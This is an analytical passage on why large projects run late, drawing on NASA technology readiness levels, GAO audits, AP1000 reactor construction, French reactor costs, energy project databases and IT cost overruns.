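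A project manager can use the two curves to set a schedule margin, the extra time needed to reduce the chance of exceeding the plan to an acceptable level. Dubos and colleagues assumed that overruns at each level follow a normal distribution. They took the average from the first curve and estimated the standard deviation as a quarter of the gap between the best and worst overruns, with the best set at zero.

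Suppose the manager will accept a 20% chance of being late. In a normal distribution, 20% of outcomes lie more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the margin is the average plus 0.84 standard deviations:

- **Level 6:** the average is 8.29 × e^(−3.36) = 0.29, and the standard deviation is 0.67 / 4 = 0.17. The margin is 0.29 + 0.84 × 0.17 = 0.43, or 43%.
- **Level 4:** the average is 8.29 × e^(−2.24) = 0.88, and the standard deviation is 2.09 / 4 = 0.52. The margin is 0.88 + 0.84 × 0.52 = 1.32, or 132%.

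A project planned for five years would take about seven with technology at readiness level 6 and more than eleven and a half at level 4. Dubos and colleagues calculate that adding 40% to the schedule leaves about a 20% chance of being late at level 6 and about an 80% chance at level 4.

### Conrow's criticism

The analyst Edmund Conrow challenged this use of readiness levels in two papers. His first objection is to averaging them. Readiness levels are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but the distances between them are not defined, and Conrow (2011) warns in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients* that arithmetic on them introduces errors.

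For example, suppose that a component at level 4 needs five more years of work, one at level 6 needs two years, and one at level 8 needs six months. A spacecraft with half its budget at level 4 and half at level 8 has an average readiness of 6, the same as a spacecraft with every component at level 6. But the first spacecraft's components need an average of 2.75 years of further work, while the second's need two.

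Conrow proposed replacing technology readiness levels with numbers whose differences are meaningful. He estimated them with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns paired judgements of relative importance into weights. Averaging these numbers is easier to defend than averaging the levels, but they are still based on judgement rather than measured time.

Later that year, Conrow (2011) used the same 28 programmes in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* to re-examine the link between readiness and schedule risk, the choice of probability distributions, and the modelling of schedule change.

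The choice of distribution matters because a project can finish several hundred per cent late but not much more than 100% early. With the fitted figures for level 4, a normal distribution implies that about one programme in twenty will finish ahead of schedule, although the earliest finishers in the data finished only about on time. Dubos and colleagues conceded that they had too little data to identify the true distribution. They said they had assumed a normal one to introduce the method, and that others could substitute a better one.

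The margins are also too small because they are based on taking a quarter of the range as the standard deviation, a rule of thumb that works for samples of about 30. In a sample of six from a normal distribution, the range averages only about 2.5 standard deviations, so the rule underestimates the spread. Correcting for this raises the level 6 margin from 43% to about 51% and the level 4 margin from 132% to almost 160%.

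These objections don't change the direction of the effect. The average overrun falls at every step from level 4 to level 8, and if readiness made no difference, five groups would fall in that order by chance only about once in 120 times. Unequal distances between levels can't reverse this order, although they could move a programme near a boundary into a neighbouring group. The large gap between levels 5 and 6 is more believable than the one-point gap between 6 and 7.

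The exact margins are much less certain, as are any estimates from the curve outside the range of the data. For example, the formula gives an average overrun of 270% at level 2, but no programme in the data started below level 4.

Dubos and colleagues name the system's complexity and its manager's experience as other possible influences on delay, and readiness may be a proxy for either. If NASA tended to start its most complicated spacecraft with the least mature technology, the curve would combine the effects of complexity and immaturity, and 28 programmes are too few to separate them.

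### Parts of unequal maturity

In *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* (2010), published the year before Conrow's papers, Dubos and Saleh dropped two of the weaker assumptions. They gave each instrument its own readiness level instead of averaging, and they replaced the normal distribution with a lognormal one, which has a long tail of late outcomes and no negative values.

One simulation treated the time to deliver a spacecraft as the sum of three stages. The first lasts until the slowest instrument is ready. The second is integration and testing, which took about 4.8 months plus 4.5 months per instrument in records of 21 NASA spacecraft. The third is shipping and launch preparation, which averaged 4.7 months. The simulation drew random durations for each stage thousands of times and recorded the totals.

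The slowest instrument sets the length of the first stage because engineers can't finish assembling the spacecraft without it. In a two-instrument spacecraft with one instrument at level 4, making the other more mature hardly shortened the project.

On larger spacecraft, six instruments at level 6 took an average of 78 months to deliver. Six at levels 4, 4, 4, 6, 9 and 9, which also average 6, took 102 months, or 31% longer. The 2007 curve would give both spacecraft the same expected overrun of 29%.

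A planner who knew the instruments were immature could allow for those 24 extra months, but they become an overrun when the planner bases the schedule on the average.

The model also bears on whether large projects run late because of their size. A spacecraft with six mature instruments (level 9) took 25 months longer than one with a single mature instrument. At level 4, the same increase in size added 47 months, so size and immaturity compounded each other. Some of the added time is for extra testing, and some is spent waiting until every instrument is ready. If each of six instruments independently has an 80% chance of being ready on a given date, the chance that all six are ready is only 26%.

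These results are simulated, and the most important one follows from an assumption. The model makes the spacecraft wait for its last instrument, so the least mature instrument was bound to dominate. The assumption has some support. Dubos and Saleh examined the master schedules of several past NASA missions and found that the spacecraft's body was usually finished no later than the last instrument. They also cite SBIRS High, an American missile-warning satellite programme, where engineers had to make 39 changes to the first of two infrared sensors to reduce electromagnetic noise. The changes delayed the sensor by ten months and put the rest of the schedule at risk.

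The original team considered using the lowest readiness level in each programme instead of a weighted average, but rejected it because it would give a trivial part as much influence as a central one. The average can hide a cheap part that is holding up everything else, while the minimum can exaggerate the importance of one that engineers could easily replace.

### Maturity before commitment

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Because immature technology is linked to delay, it advises agencies to finish developing a technology before they commit to a product that depends on it. The threshold is technology readiness level 7 for weapons, but level 6 for satellites because testing in space is so difficult.

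Even programmes that meet these thresholds are likely to finish late. In the 28 NASA programmes, the average overrun was 20% at level 6 and 19% at level 7.

The Department of Defense often starts programmes earlier than GAO advises. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers a fast-track route that is supposed to produce a working prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies, some at technology readiness level 3 or 4. Eight of those 18 are still on the route, and seven still have immature technologies. Two programmes with immature technologies, both for hypersonic weapons, have delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year.

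GAO contrasts these with the F-15EX fighter, which entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, so its success could be due to mature components or to a design that the manufacturer had been building for decades. GAO also doesn't compare the average overruns of mature and immature programmes, so its evidence provides examples of the link but little indication of its strength.

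Some programmes never rated their technologies. Eleven have started on the fast track since 2018 without identifying their critical technologies. The Army identified the critical technologies in its XM30 infantry vehicle seven years after putting it on this track, and several turned out to be immature.

Official dates can also understate delay for years. GAO looked closely at 32 major programmes and found that only two had officially postponed their first operational date by more than about a year since the previous assessment. Eight others had postponed the tests and reviews that precede it, and six were working out new dates. The first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, but the programme's operational date has moved by only six months. Schedule overrun calculated partway through a programme is therefore likely to be too low.

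Three programmes were cancelled or heading for cancellation, so no average of overruns will include them. One is a GPS satellite control system on which the Air Force had spent more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO attributes all three decisions to development problems that had greatly extended the schedules.

The Department of Defense agreed with a recommendation that it require fast-track programmes to start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. A programme that does this can field a first version without the immature technologies and add them later.

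NASA's rules follow the advice more closely. Project teams are supposed to complete technology development before the preliminary design review, and managers set the official cost and schedule only after that. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) lists 11 projects with critical technologies, nine of which had reached level 6 by the review.

GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports that only two of the agency's 18 major projects in development slipped over the past year, by one month each. This looks far better than the defence record, but part of the difference arises because the agencies start measuring delays at different points. NASA does the most uncertain work before it officially commits to a schedule, so delays in that work don't appear as overruns, though they lengthen the wait for the spacecraft just as much.

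The 18 NASA projects are also a combined 14 years behind their official schedules, and three of them account for about two-thirds of that delay: the Orion crew capsule, a quiet supersonic aircraft and NISAR, a radar satellite built with India. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects also accounted for almost half of all cost overruns since 2009. A normal distribution is a poor fit for such a record, and a margin based on one would be too small for the worst cases.

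Some of these delays were unrelated to immature technology. NISAR launched more than two and a half years after its original date. The last three months of that delay came from a launch failure on a separate Indian mission, which investigators had to explain before NISAR could fly.

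## The same reactor design built twice

Novelty and complexity are hard to separate in weapons and spacecraft programmes. A cleaner test would be to build one design, find its faults, and then build it again. AP1000 reactor construction comes close to this.

The AP1000 is a pressurised water reactor that the American firm Westinghouse designed to produce about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. In an accident it cools its core by gravity and natural circulation, so it needs fewer pumps and pipes than older reactors, and crews assemble much of it from large prefabricated modules. Builders started eight AP1000s between 2009 and 2013, four in China and four in the United States. Chinese firms later began a second series, mostly of the CAP1000, their own version of the design. The two series form what economists call a natural experiment, a comparison between groups that no researcher set up. They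 differ in more than novelty, which limits what the comparison can prove.

### Planned and actual durations

Spangler and colleagues time each reactor from first nuclear concrete, when crews pour the base of the reactor building, to commercial operation. The overruns below are based on their dates.

| Reactor | First concrete | Planned years | Actual years | Schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
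| Sanmen 1 (China) | April 2009 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 109% |
| Haiyang 1 (China) | September 2009 | 5 | 9.1 | 82% |
| Sanmen 2 (China) | December 2009 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 98% |
| Haiyang 2 (China) | June 2010 | 5 | 8.6 | 72% |
| Vogtle 3 (US) | March 2013 | 4 | 10.3 | about 160% |
| Vogtle 4 (US) | November 2013 | 4 | 10.4 | 160% |
| Shidao Bay CAP1400 (China) | June 2019 | 4.7 | 5.3, to grid connection | at least 13% |

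The six AP1000s that entered service took between 1.7 and 2.6 times as long as planned. The other two, at V.C. Summer, never entered service. A 2006 paper, from before anyone had ordered an AP1000, allowed three and a half years for the same work. The Chinese planners allowed at least a year more, so the plans were not especially optimistic for the time.

Delay and cost growth diverged here, as they did in the cost model of 1980s American reactors. The Sanmen pair took about twice as long as planned but cost about 54% more than the original estimate. The cost of Vogtle's two reactors rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion, an increase of 150%. Neither percentage accounts for inflation.

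Haiyang 2 took ten months less to build than Sanmen 1, which Spangler and colleagues count as early learning. The difference could instead come from when construction started. Builders started the four Chinese reactors over fourteen months but brought them all into service within sixteen weeks of one another. If a shared problem was delaying all four, the last to start would have had the shortest wait for the fix, even if its builders worked no faster.

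### What went wrong the first time

Part of the American trouble came from licensing. Under the older process, a utility got a permit to build and later a separate licence to operate. Vogtle was the first project to complete a newer process that combines the two. The newer process requires a complete design before construction begins, and any later change needs a request to the regulator, inspections and a final approval. The owners started with an incomplete design anyway, which led to the 187 licence amendment requests. A rule meant to discourage late changes slowed each one.

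The construction method left little room for such changes. Crews build an AP1000 with the top open and lower the big modules in by crane, including one that weighs more than 1,000 tonnes. The lifts have to follow a strict sequence, so a late or faulty module, like those from the Louisiana factory, can delay everything that goes in after it. Bechtel also found that the master schedule at V.C. Summer lacked detail and that nobody had clear authority over the whole job.

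The Chinese projects had a different regulator and different builders but still ran about four years late. The reactor coolant pumps needed extensive redesign and retesting. Engineers had to revise the design as safety standards changed, partly in response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, and contractors struggled to coordinate modular construction. Fukushima would probably have delayed a familiar reactor too. The pump problems are more clearly due to novelty, since nobody had yet run the pumps in a working AP1000.

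Outside events also delayed Vogtle. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, which halted work until the owner, Southern Company, brought in Bechtel. Spangler and colleagues attribute 10 months of delay to the bankruptcy and 3 to 6 to the COVID-19 pandemic. Subtracting these from a total of 130 months leaves 114 to 117, which is still about 140% over a four-year plan. This adjustment is probably too generous, because cost overruns at Vogtle helped to bankrupt Westinghouse, so at least some of the 10 months should count against the project.

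### The second series in China

Construction of Sanmen 3, the first CAP1000 in China's second series, started in June 2022, almost four years after Sanmen 1 entered service. By early 2025, builders had started nine CAP1000s and finished none, so Spangler and colleagues compared the two series by the average number of days from first concrete to each of five early milestones. They included the larger CAP1400 in the second series where they had data for it.

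| Milestone | First series | Second series | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary building module in place | 143 | 74 | 69 |
| Steam generator and refuelling module in place | 314 | 197 | 117 |
| Refuelling water tank module in place | 684 | 346 | 338 |
| Reactor vessel installed | 1,249 | 547 | 702 |
| Top of the containment vessel in place | 1,641 | 797 | 844 |

On average, the second series reached these points 48% sooner. The coefficient of variation across reactors (the standard deviation divided by the average) also fell by 60%, so the standard deviation itself fell by nearly 80%. For anyone setting a date, the narrower spread may matter as much as the shorter average, because it allows a smaller margin.

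The first of two weaknesses in these figures is that they cover only the first half of the project. In the first series, the top of the containment vessel was installed after 1,641 days on average, and commercial operation began after about 3,280. Most of the testing, which is when the chemical plants ran into their hidden design faults, happens in the second half.

The second weakness is a selection effect. The average for each milestone includes only reactors that have reached it. A reactor started in mid-2024 could not have had its vessel installed by early 2025, and a slow one started in 2023 might not have either. The later rows of the table therefore lean towards reactors that started early or were built quickly, which makes both the average time and the spread look smaller than they are.

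News from 2026 removes some of the doubt about the second half. Engineers at Sanmen 3 ran the turbine on non-nuclear steam by mid-June, according to the Securities Times notice *三门核电3号机组汽轮机非核蒸汽冲转成功*. World Nuclear News' *Hot tests completed at third Haiyang unit* (2026) reports that hot testing at Haiyang 3 ended on 13 August. Hot tests bring the coolant system to operating temperature and pressure before fuel loading. Haiyang 3 reached this stage about 4.1 years after first concrete, and its owner, the State Power Investment Corporation, aimed to connect it to the grid before the end of the year.

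This gives a rough check on the 48% figure. Reactors in the first series took an average of 3,205 days to reach the grid. A 48% cut would bring that to about 1,670 days, or late January 2027 for Haiyang 3. If the owner meets its target, Haiyang 3 will take at most 1,638 days. So the gain from the early milestones seems to have lasted through most of the testing, at least in one of the two reactors that started first.

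Haiyang 3 is due to start commercial operation in 2027, between 4.5 and 5.5 years after first concrete. The plan was about 4.7 years, so it could finish slightly early or up to 17% late. Even a 17% overrun would be far smaller than the 82% overrun at Haiyang 1.

Planners allowed about the same time for both series, 4.5 to 5 years for the first and about 4.7 for the second. If the second series finishes roughly on time, almost all of the fall in schedule overrun will have come from faster building. A forecaster who had assumed the second series would take as long as the first would have expected nine years and been badly wrong.

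### Other reasons for the speed-up

The second series differs from the first in design and sourcing as well as order. The CAP1000's designers simplified the civil works, raised the share of Chinese content to over 80%, and made changes to reduce the problems with module tolerances that slowed the first series. Some of these changes are lessons from the first series, so they are part of the expected benefit of repetition. Local sourcing is harder to classify, since a country can build up its suppliers without repeating a design.

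Low wages and central planning, often credited for Chinese speed, help to explain why Sanmen cost so much less than Vogtle, but they can't explain why China was slow the first time, when it had both. The industry around the reactor may have changed between 2009 and 2022, as China kept building other reactors and its state-owned firms passed experience between projects.

Changjiang 3, which uses a different design called the Hualong One, took about five and a half years to build, from first concrete in March 2021 to commercial operation in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026). That is at the slow end of what now looks likely for Haiyang 3. One reactor is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that five years or so is normal for Chinese builders today and that the first AP1000s were the exception. To tell whether the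 industry improved or builders came to understand the AP1000 better, one would also need to know how long familiar Chinese reactors took while the first AP1000s were running late.

A better explanation for a gain this large than ordinary learning by doing is that builders had to find and fix a set of faults in the first series and could avoid most of them at once in the second. At NETL's learning rate of 6% for each doubling of the number of units built, the fifth unit would be only about 13% quicker to build than the first. Sanmen 3 was the fifth reactor of essentially this design in China, and its series is running about 48% faster than the first series. Steady learning would have to save about 25% with each doubling to produce a gain of that size.

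Spangler and colleagues reach a similar split in their model of American costs. They project that the cost per kilowatt of an AP1000 could eventually fall by 64% from the Vogtle level. Avoiding rework accounts for 35 percentage points, better labour productivity for 16, and experience and standardisation for only 13. These shares depend on the model's assumptions and measure cost, so they are at best a reasoned guess about delay. They are still useful because they separate the savings from getting better at a task from the savings from not having to redo it.

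### Thirty years without practice

The Vogtle project was new in more ways than its reactor. *Vogtle Unit 4 Becomes Standard for AP1000 Construction* (2026), published by plant co-owner MEAG Power, describes the project as the first AP1000s in the United States, the first new nuclear construction there in more than 30 years, and the first reactors under the new licensing process.

Spangler and colleagues separate the second of these from the rest and call it "first in a long time". An industry that stops building loses its welders, supervisors and the factories that can make nuclear parts. Both American sites had acute shortages of qualified craft workers. A company that returned after 30 years to build an old, proven reactor would have the same problem, unlike one that built a new reactor after a decade of steady work. Planners who treat a long gap as a form of novelty will therefore miss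 that the remedy is training and orders instead of design work.

The first Chinese reactors of this design allow a guess at how much the long break in American reactor construction delayed Vogtle. China had been building reactors for decades, so Sanmen 1 faced the new design without the long break, and it took 113 months. Vogtle faced both and took 114 to 117 months, excluding delays from the bankruptcy and the pandemic. On its face, this means that lost skills added almost no time and the new design caused nearly all of the overrun.

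That reading is too simple because the projects faced different conditions. Vogtle started four years after Sanmen and should have learned something from it, while the Chinese projects had to respond to the Fukushima accident in the middle of construction. The American reactors also had protection against aircraft impact that the first Chinese ones lacked. Still, the comparison rules out the claim that the AP1000 ran late mainly because Americans had forgotten how to build reactors.

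Vogtle 3 and Vogtle 4 took 10.3 and 10.4 years to build, even though the same workers built both and could apply what they learned on the first. The times between milestones also show no consistent improvement. But Spangler and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy report that Vogtle 4 cost about 20% less than Vogtle 3, that crews completed key tests 38% to 76% faster, and that requests for engineering help fell by about half.

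The two sets of results are compatible. The reactors shared a workforce, so rework on Unit 3 took people away from Unit 4, which usually ran about a year behind. Milestone dates show when a task ended but not how much labour it took, so a crew could have worked more efficiently on Unit 4 and still finished no sooner. Building two copies almost at the same time may save money, but it leaves little chance to avoid repeating the first one's delays on the second.

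Westinghouse has asked the regulator to update the AP1000's certification to match Vogtle 4 as built, and MEAG Power describes that plant as the new reference for American projects. In effect, the industry got a finished design only by building a reactor. The US government signed an $80 billion deal in 2025 for ten more AP1000s, with construction to start by 2030.

Spangler and colleagues project that the next two-reactor plant in the United States will take about 7 years to build, the one after it 6, and the fourth 5.5. These projections assume steady building without long pauses between projects. A start in 2030 would come six years after Vogtle 4 entered service, which is long enough for many of the workers who built it to find other jobs. If a planner again promises four years and the project takes seven, it will overrun by 75% despite being three years faster than Vogtle.

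### A larger reactor, nearly on time

The CAP1400 at Shidao Bay is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that novelty causes delay. Chinese engineers raised the AP1000's output by about a quarter, to 1,400 megawatts, and redesigned the safety systems and key equipment, so the reactor was new as well as bigger. Its first unit reached the grid in 1,961 days, 39% less time than the average for the first series of Chinese AP1000s.

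China's record with this reactor is good, but Spangler and colleagues slightly overstate it when they say that China "effectively met" its five-year target. The 56-month plan ran to commercial operation, while the 5.3 years runs only to grid connection. The first Chinese AP1000s took about two and a half months to go from grid connection to commercial operation. If the CAP1400 took as long, it needed about 5.6 years in total and overran its plan by about 20%.

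Measuring from first concrete also leaves out earlier delays. Spangler and colleagues blame the project's early delays mainly on Fukushima, which happened eight years before first concrete, so any time lost to the accident must have been lost before construction began. NASA's schedule figures similarly leave out early delays because the agency sets its official schedule after the riskiest development work.

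The wait may also have helped the reactor go up quickly. Builders poured its first concrete nine months after Sanmen 1 entered service, so its designers could use what they had learned about pumps and modules from the AP1000. They also had years to complete their own drawings. The American projects had neither advantage. This reactor project also met two of RAND's three conditions for a better follow-on plant, but not the one about avoiding unnecessary changes.

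A moderately larger version of a recently debugged design can come close to its schedule, though one reactor isn't enough to show how much larger the design could have been and still done so. The conclusion also depends on how the reactors are classified. By the usual definition, the CAP1400 was first-of-a-kind and Vogtle 3 was the sixth AP1000 to start construction, yet the CAP1400 came much closer to its schedule. How much the builders knew when they started predicts the outcome better than whether the reactor was labeled first-of-a-kind.

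### The French fleet

France has the longest record of building reactors to a few standard designs, and researchers disagree about what it shows. The state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 of them in three sizes: 34 of 900 megawatts, then 20 of 1,300, then four of 1,450. EDF was the only builder and the only customer, and safety rules were stable, which should have favored learning by doing.

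In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler estimated that the cost per kilowatt, after inflation, had instead risen by a factor of about 3.5 between the reactors of 1974 and those of the 1990s. Economists call such a rise negative learning. Grubler reasoned that if costs climbed even under these conditions, escalation might be inherent in nuclear power.

Grubler had to work from EDF's annual investment reports, because nobody had published the cost of each reactor. France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published those costs in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, compared the two sets of figures and found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors and too high for the late ones. Costs rose by an average of 3.76% a year, while his figures implied 8.97%. Over fifteen years, the lower rate makes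 a reactor 1.7 times as expensive and the higher rate makes it 3.6 times as expensive.

The escalation is therefore smaller in the audited figures, but the first type of reactor that EDF built was still the cheapest on average, and each later type cost more.

The harder task was to find out why. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque set up a regression for each pair of reactors:

ln C = β₀ + β₁ ln K + β₂A + β₃S + β₄M + β₅U + β₆H + β₇ ln T + error

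C is the construction cost per megawatt, K is capacity and T is construction time. A is the number of reactors EDF had already completed, S is the number of those of the same size, and M is the number of those of the same type. U and H measure the reactor's later safety performance by unplanned losses of output and automatic shutdowns.

The first attempt to separate the effects of reactor capacity and experience on cost failed. EDF built bigger reactors as it gained experience, so capacity and total experience were highly correlated (0.87), and none of the regression's estimates was statistically significant.

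They then turned to principal component regression. This method combines the variables into new ones that are uncorrelated with each other, drops those that carry the least information, and runs the regression on what remains. The results separate three effects that Grubler's trend had merged:

- Total experience did not make reactors cheaper.
- Larger reactors cost more per megawatt, so there were no economies of scale.
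- Experience with the same size and type of reactor did lower the cost.

The third result is plausible partly because the number of earlier reactors of the same type has a correlation of only −0.02 with the total number of earlier reactors. This makes the two kinds of experience much easier to separate than size and total experience. But there are only 29 pairs of reactors for seven explanatory variables, and the estimates depend on which components the analyst drops. The evidence for learning within a type is suggestive, and the evidence that size cancelled out that learning is a little stronger because American studies found the same thing.

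Grubler and his critics also disagree less than they appear to. Grubler attributed the steep cost rise at the end of the programme to the "gradual erosion of EDF determination to standardize". If so, the late reactors were expensive because they were no longer copies, and "negative learning" describes a fleet whose design kept changing.

These results concern cost. The records of construction time don't include planned durations, so nobody can calculate schedule overrun from them. They do show that bigger French reactors took longer to build, with a correlation of 0.82 between the logarithms of capacity and construction time. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque connect this to an older hypothesis that firms used what they learned from experience to build bigger reactors, which were more complex and therefore took longer to build.

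The American fleet, which had almost no standardisation, shows the same pattern more strongly. The last of its 104 reactors cost about seven times as much per megawatt as the first. Most studies that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque review found that larger reactors cost more per megawatt, which Cantor and Hewlett attributed to more difficult management and closer attention from regulators. Costs fell with experience only where the utility ran the construction itself. Cantor and Hewlett suspected that outside contractors also became more efficient with experience but had enough market power to keep the savings. McCabe blamed cost-reimbursement contracts, which gave contractors little reason to cut costs.

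## Comparisons across many types of project

Comparing reactors with one another can't show how much of their delay comes from novelty, size or the particular difficulty of nuclear construction. Several research teams have compiled records of hundreds or thousands of projects of many types, which makes it easier to separate these causes. Their databases usually include a project's size, but almost none record whether it was the first of its kind, so researchers studying novelty have to infer it from the type of project or the year of construction.

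### Which energy projects run late

One of the largest comparisons is *Beyond economies of scale* (2025), by Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University. It covers 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. According to Hurley's summary for the university, the average project took almost two years longer than planned and cost 40% more.

The averages vary widely by technology in figures from pv magazine and Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*. A minus sign means projects came in under budget.

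| Technology | Average cost overrun | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 102.5% | 35 months (64% of the plan) |
| Hydropower | 36.7% | 27 months |
| Geothermal | 20.7% | 11 months (59% of the plan) |
| Solar | −2.2% | One month, if late at all |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% | One month, if late at all |

Geothermal plants are another case in which cost overrun is a poor guide to delay. Their average cost overrun was only a fifth of the nuclear figure, but their average schedule overrun was nearly as large in percentage terms. Dividing the average delay by the average percentage overrun gives a planned schedule of roughly 19 months for a geothermal plant and 55 for a reactor, so an eleven-month delay adds more than half to a geothermal plant's schedule.

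pv magazine reports a 40% schedule overrun for the whole sample, but the other two summaries give that figure for cost, so pv magazine's figure is probably a mistake.

Hurley reports significant delays and cost overruns in hydrogen and carbon capture projects, but their average cost overruns, 6.4% and 14.9%, were far below the figure for hydropower, which engineers have used for more than a century. If new technology were the main cause of overruns, hydropower should have had the smaller ones. One explanation is that each dam has to suit its own valley and rock, so it is partly new even though the technology is old. The comparison is imperfect because chemical firms have made hydrogen from natural gas for decades, so some of the hydrogen plants may not have been novel.

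### Size within a type and between types

The 662 projects together cost $1.358 trillion against a budget of $812 billion, an overrun of about 67%. Since the average project overran by about 40%, projects with bigger budgets must have tended to have bigger percentage overruns.

Sovacool and Ryu looked for the capacity at which cost overruns start to worsen. Analysts typically find such a breakpoint by fitting a line relating cost overrun to capacity, letting its slope change at some capacity, and trying different capacities until the bent line fits best. Sovacool and Ryu's regressions gave two breakpoints, at 1,280 and 1,561 megawatts, and costs escalated disproportionately above the higher one.

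These figures look more exact than they are. Each new Vogtle reactor, at about 1,100 megawatts, falls below both breakpoints, but the two-reactor project is well above them. The breakpoints may also reflect technology as much as size. In an earlier database that Sovacool helped compile, the average hydropower project had a capacity of 1,865 megawatts and the average wind farm had 35. Projects above 1,561 megawatts are therefore likely to be mostly dams, nuclear plants and large fossil-fuel stations. A regression that doesn't hold technology constant will count some of the difference between a dam and a wind farm as an effect of size.

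The earlier database allows a better test, because its compilers looked at the effect of size within each technology. Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, covered 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. Grist reports these results:

| Technology | Average capacity (megawatts) | Cost overruns in larger projects |
|---|---|---|
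| Hydropower | 1,865 | Worse |
| Nuclear | 987 | No different |
| Fossil fuel and biomass | 710 | Better |
| Solar | 39 | Better |
| Wind | 35 | Better |

Larger transmission projects also did better than smaller ones. Yet when Sovacool and colleagues compared technologies, the ones with small projects had smaller and less frequent overruns. These results can both be true because solar farms do well and dams, which are larger, do badly, but a large solar farm still does better than a small one. Other solar farms are therefore a better basis for forecasting a record-breaking solar farm than large projects of other types.

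The nuclear result may be consistent with the French data, in which larger reactors cost more per megawatt, because the French figures are for actual cost, whereas an overrun also depends on the budget. If planners expected the larger reactors to cost more, the extra cost would not appear as an overrun.

*Cost Performance and Risk in the Construction of Offshore and Onshore Wind Farms*, which studies wind farms alone, reports slightly different results on size. It covers 51 farms with an average cost overrun of 6.5%. Neither a farm's total capacity nor the capacity of its individual turbines was significantly related to its overrun. Most onshore farms finished under budget, while the results for offshore farms varied more. With 51 projects, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of size, but probably not a strong one.

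Ignoring technology can distort other comparisons too. In the 401-project study, North America had by far the worst overruns of any region, but without its many nuclear plants, its record was in line with other regions or better. In the newer study, cost growth was 74% higher in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa. Power Magazine suggests that layers of oversight and regulation may be responsible, but the mix of projects could also account for much of the gap, as it did in the earlier study.

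Size could still cause delay in its own right. *Diseconomies of Scale* describes how this happens on construction sites. A very large site has many specialised crews. They cannot easily switch to other work when a scheduled activity is delayed, and what one crew learns spreads unevenly to the others.

RAND's 1988 study of civilian megaprojects covered 52 projects that each cost between $500 million and more than $10 billion in 1984 dollars. Merrow and colleagues asked whether such projects meet their goals for cost, schedule and performance, and whether they do worse than smaller ones. Much of their advice concerns institutions rather than engineering. They recommend that sponsors study the cultural, linguistic, legal and political setting while they are still defining the project, and that they train managers to understand the institutions around it. They also recommend that sponsors question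 new construction techniques and design approaches as well as new technology. A sponsor can usually do without an unproven technique more easily than without a host government's permission, so novelty may be one of the few megaproject risks that a sponsor can choose to avoid.

Sovacool and Ryu found another breakpoint at a delay of 87.5%, beyond which costs rose much faster as owners changed the scope of projects or restructured them. Sanmen 1, at 109%, was past this point, and Haiyang 1, at 82%, was just short of it. Cost can also affect delay, since an owner who is short of money will build more slowly. The link between delay and cost also depends on the technology. In the 401 projects, longer delays went with higher costs for nuclear, hydropower and transmission, but delayed solar projects became cheaper, probably because panel prices were falling while the owners waited.

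### Averages and fat tails

All of these comparisons use averages, which can mislead when a few projects go badly wrong. Suppose ten software projects each have a budget of $1 million. Nine cost exactly that, and the tenth costs $11 million. The average overrun is 100%, although no project overran by 100%. A manager who doubles every budget will set aside $9 million that the first nine projects don't need and still be $9 million short on the tenth.

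*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 IT projects. One-sixth of the projects had an average cost overrun of 200% and an average schedule overrun of almost 70%. They add 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun for all projects, so the rest must have finished about 8% under budget on average.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, then examined the distribution of cost overruns in a larger sample of 4,677 projects, from 29 firms and from US government agencies. The median project came in on budget, but the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate. The job with the worst overrun, customising workflow software, had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000.

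They found that the largest overruns follow a power law. If the ratio is the actual cost or duration divided by the estimate, then among projects in the tail:

Share with a ratio above x = (x / m)^(−k)

Here m is the ratio at which the tail begins, and k determines how fast extreme cases become rare. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report α, which equals k + 1. The fitted distribution has no finite variance when k is 2 or less, and no finite mean when k is 1 or less.

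| | Projects | m | k | Share of the tail left after each doubling of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 41% |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 2.3 | 20% |

Extreme overruns are much rarer for schedule than for cost. Among projects that ran more than 8% late, the fitted curve implies that about 24% took more than twice as long as planned and about 3% took more than five times as long. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, 12% cost more than ten times their estimate. One possible reason is that a project can spend ten times its budget by hiring more people, but few sponsors will wait ten times as long as promised. The sample also excludes terminated projects, so it may miss some of the longest delays.

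IT projects still tend to run late despite their thinner tail. The 1,355 public-sector projects in *Overspend?* (2013) took 24% longer than expected on average, though the typical one had no cost overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite an older sample of 106 software projects from one company, in which the average project took twice as long as estimated.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project. IT had the fattest tail and was the only type with a tail parameter of 1 or less. Percival, who summarised the paper in a newsletter, gives the parameter as 0.92. By Percival's figures, about 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear projects, but the 18% of IT projects that overran by more than half did so by an average of 453%. A large overrun should therefore be expected on a reactor. An IT project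 will probably not have one, but it could ruin the owner if it does.

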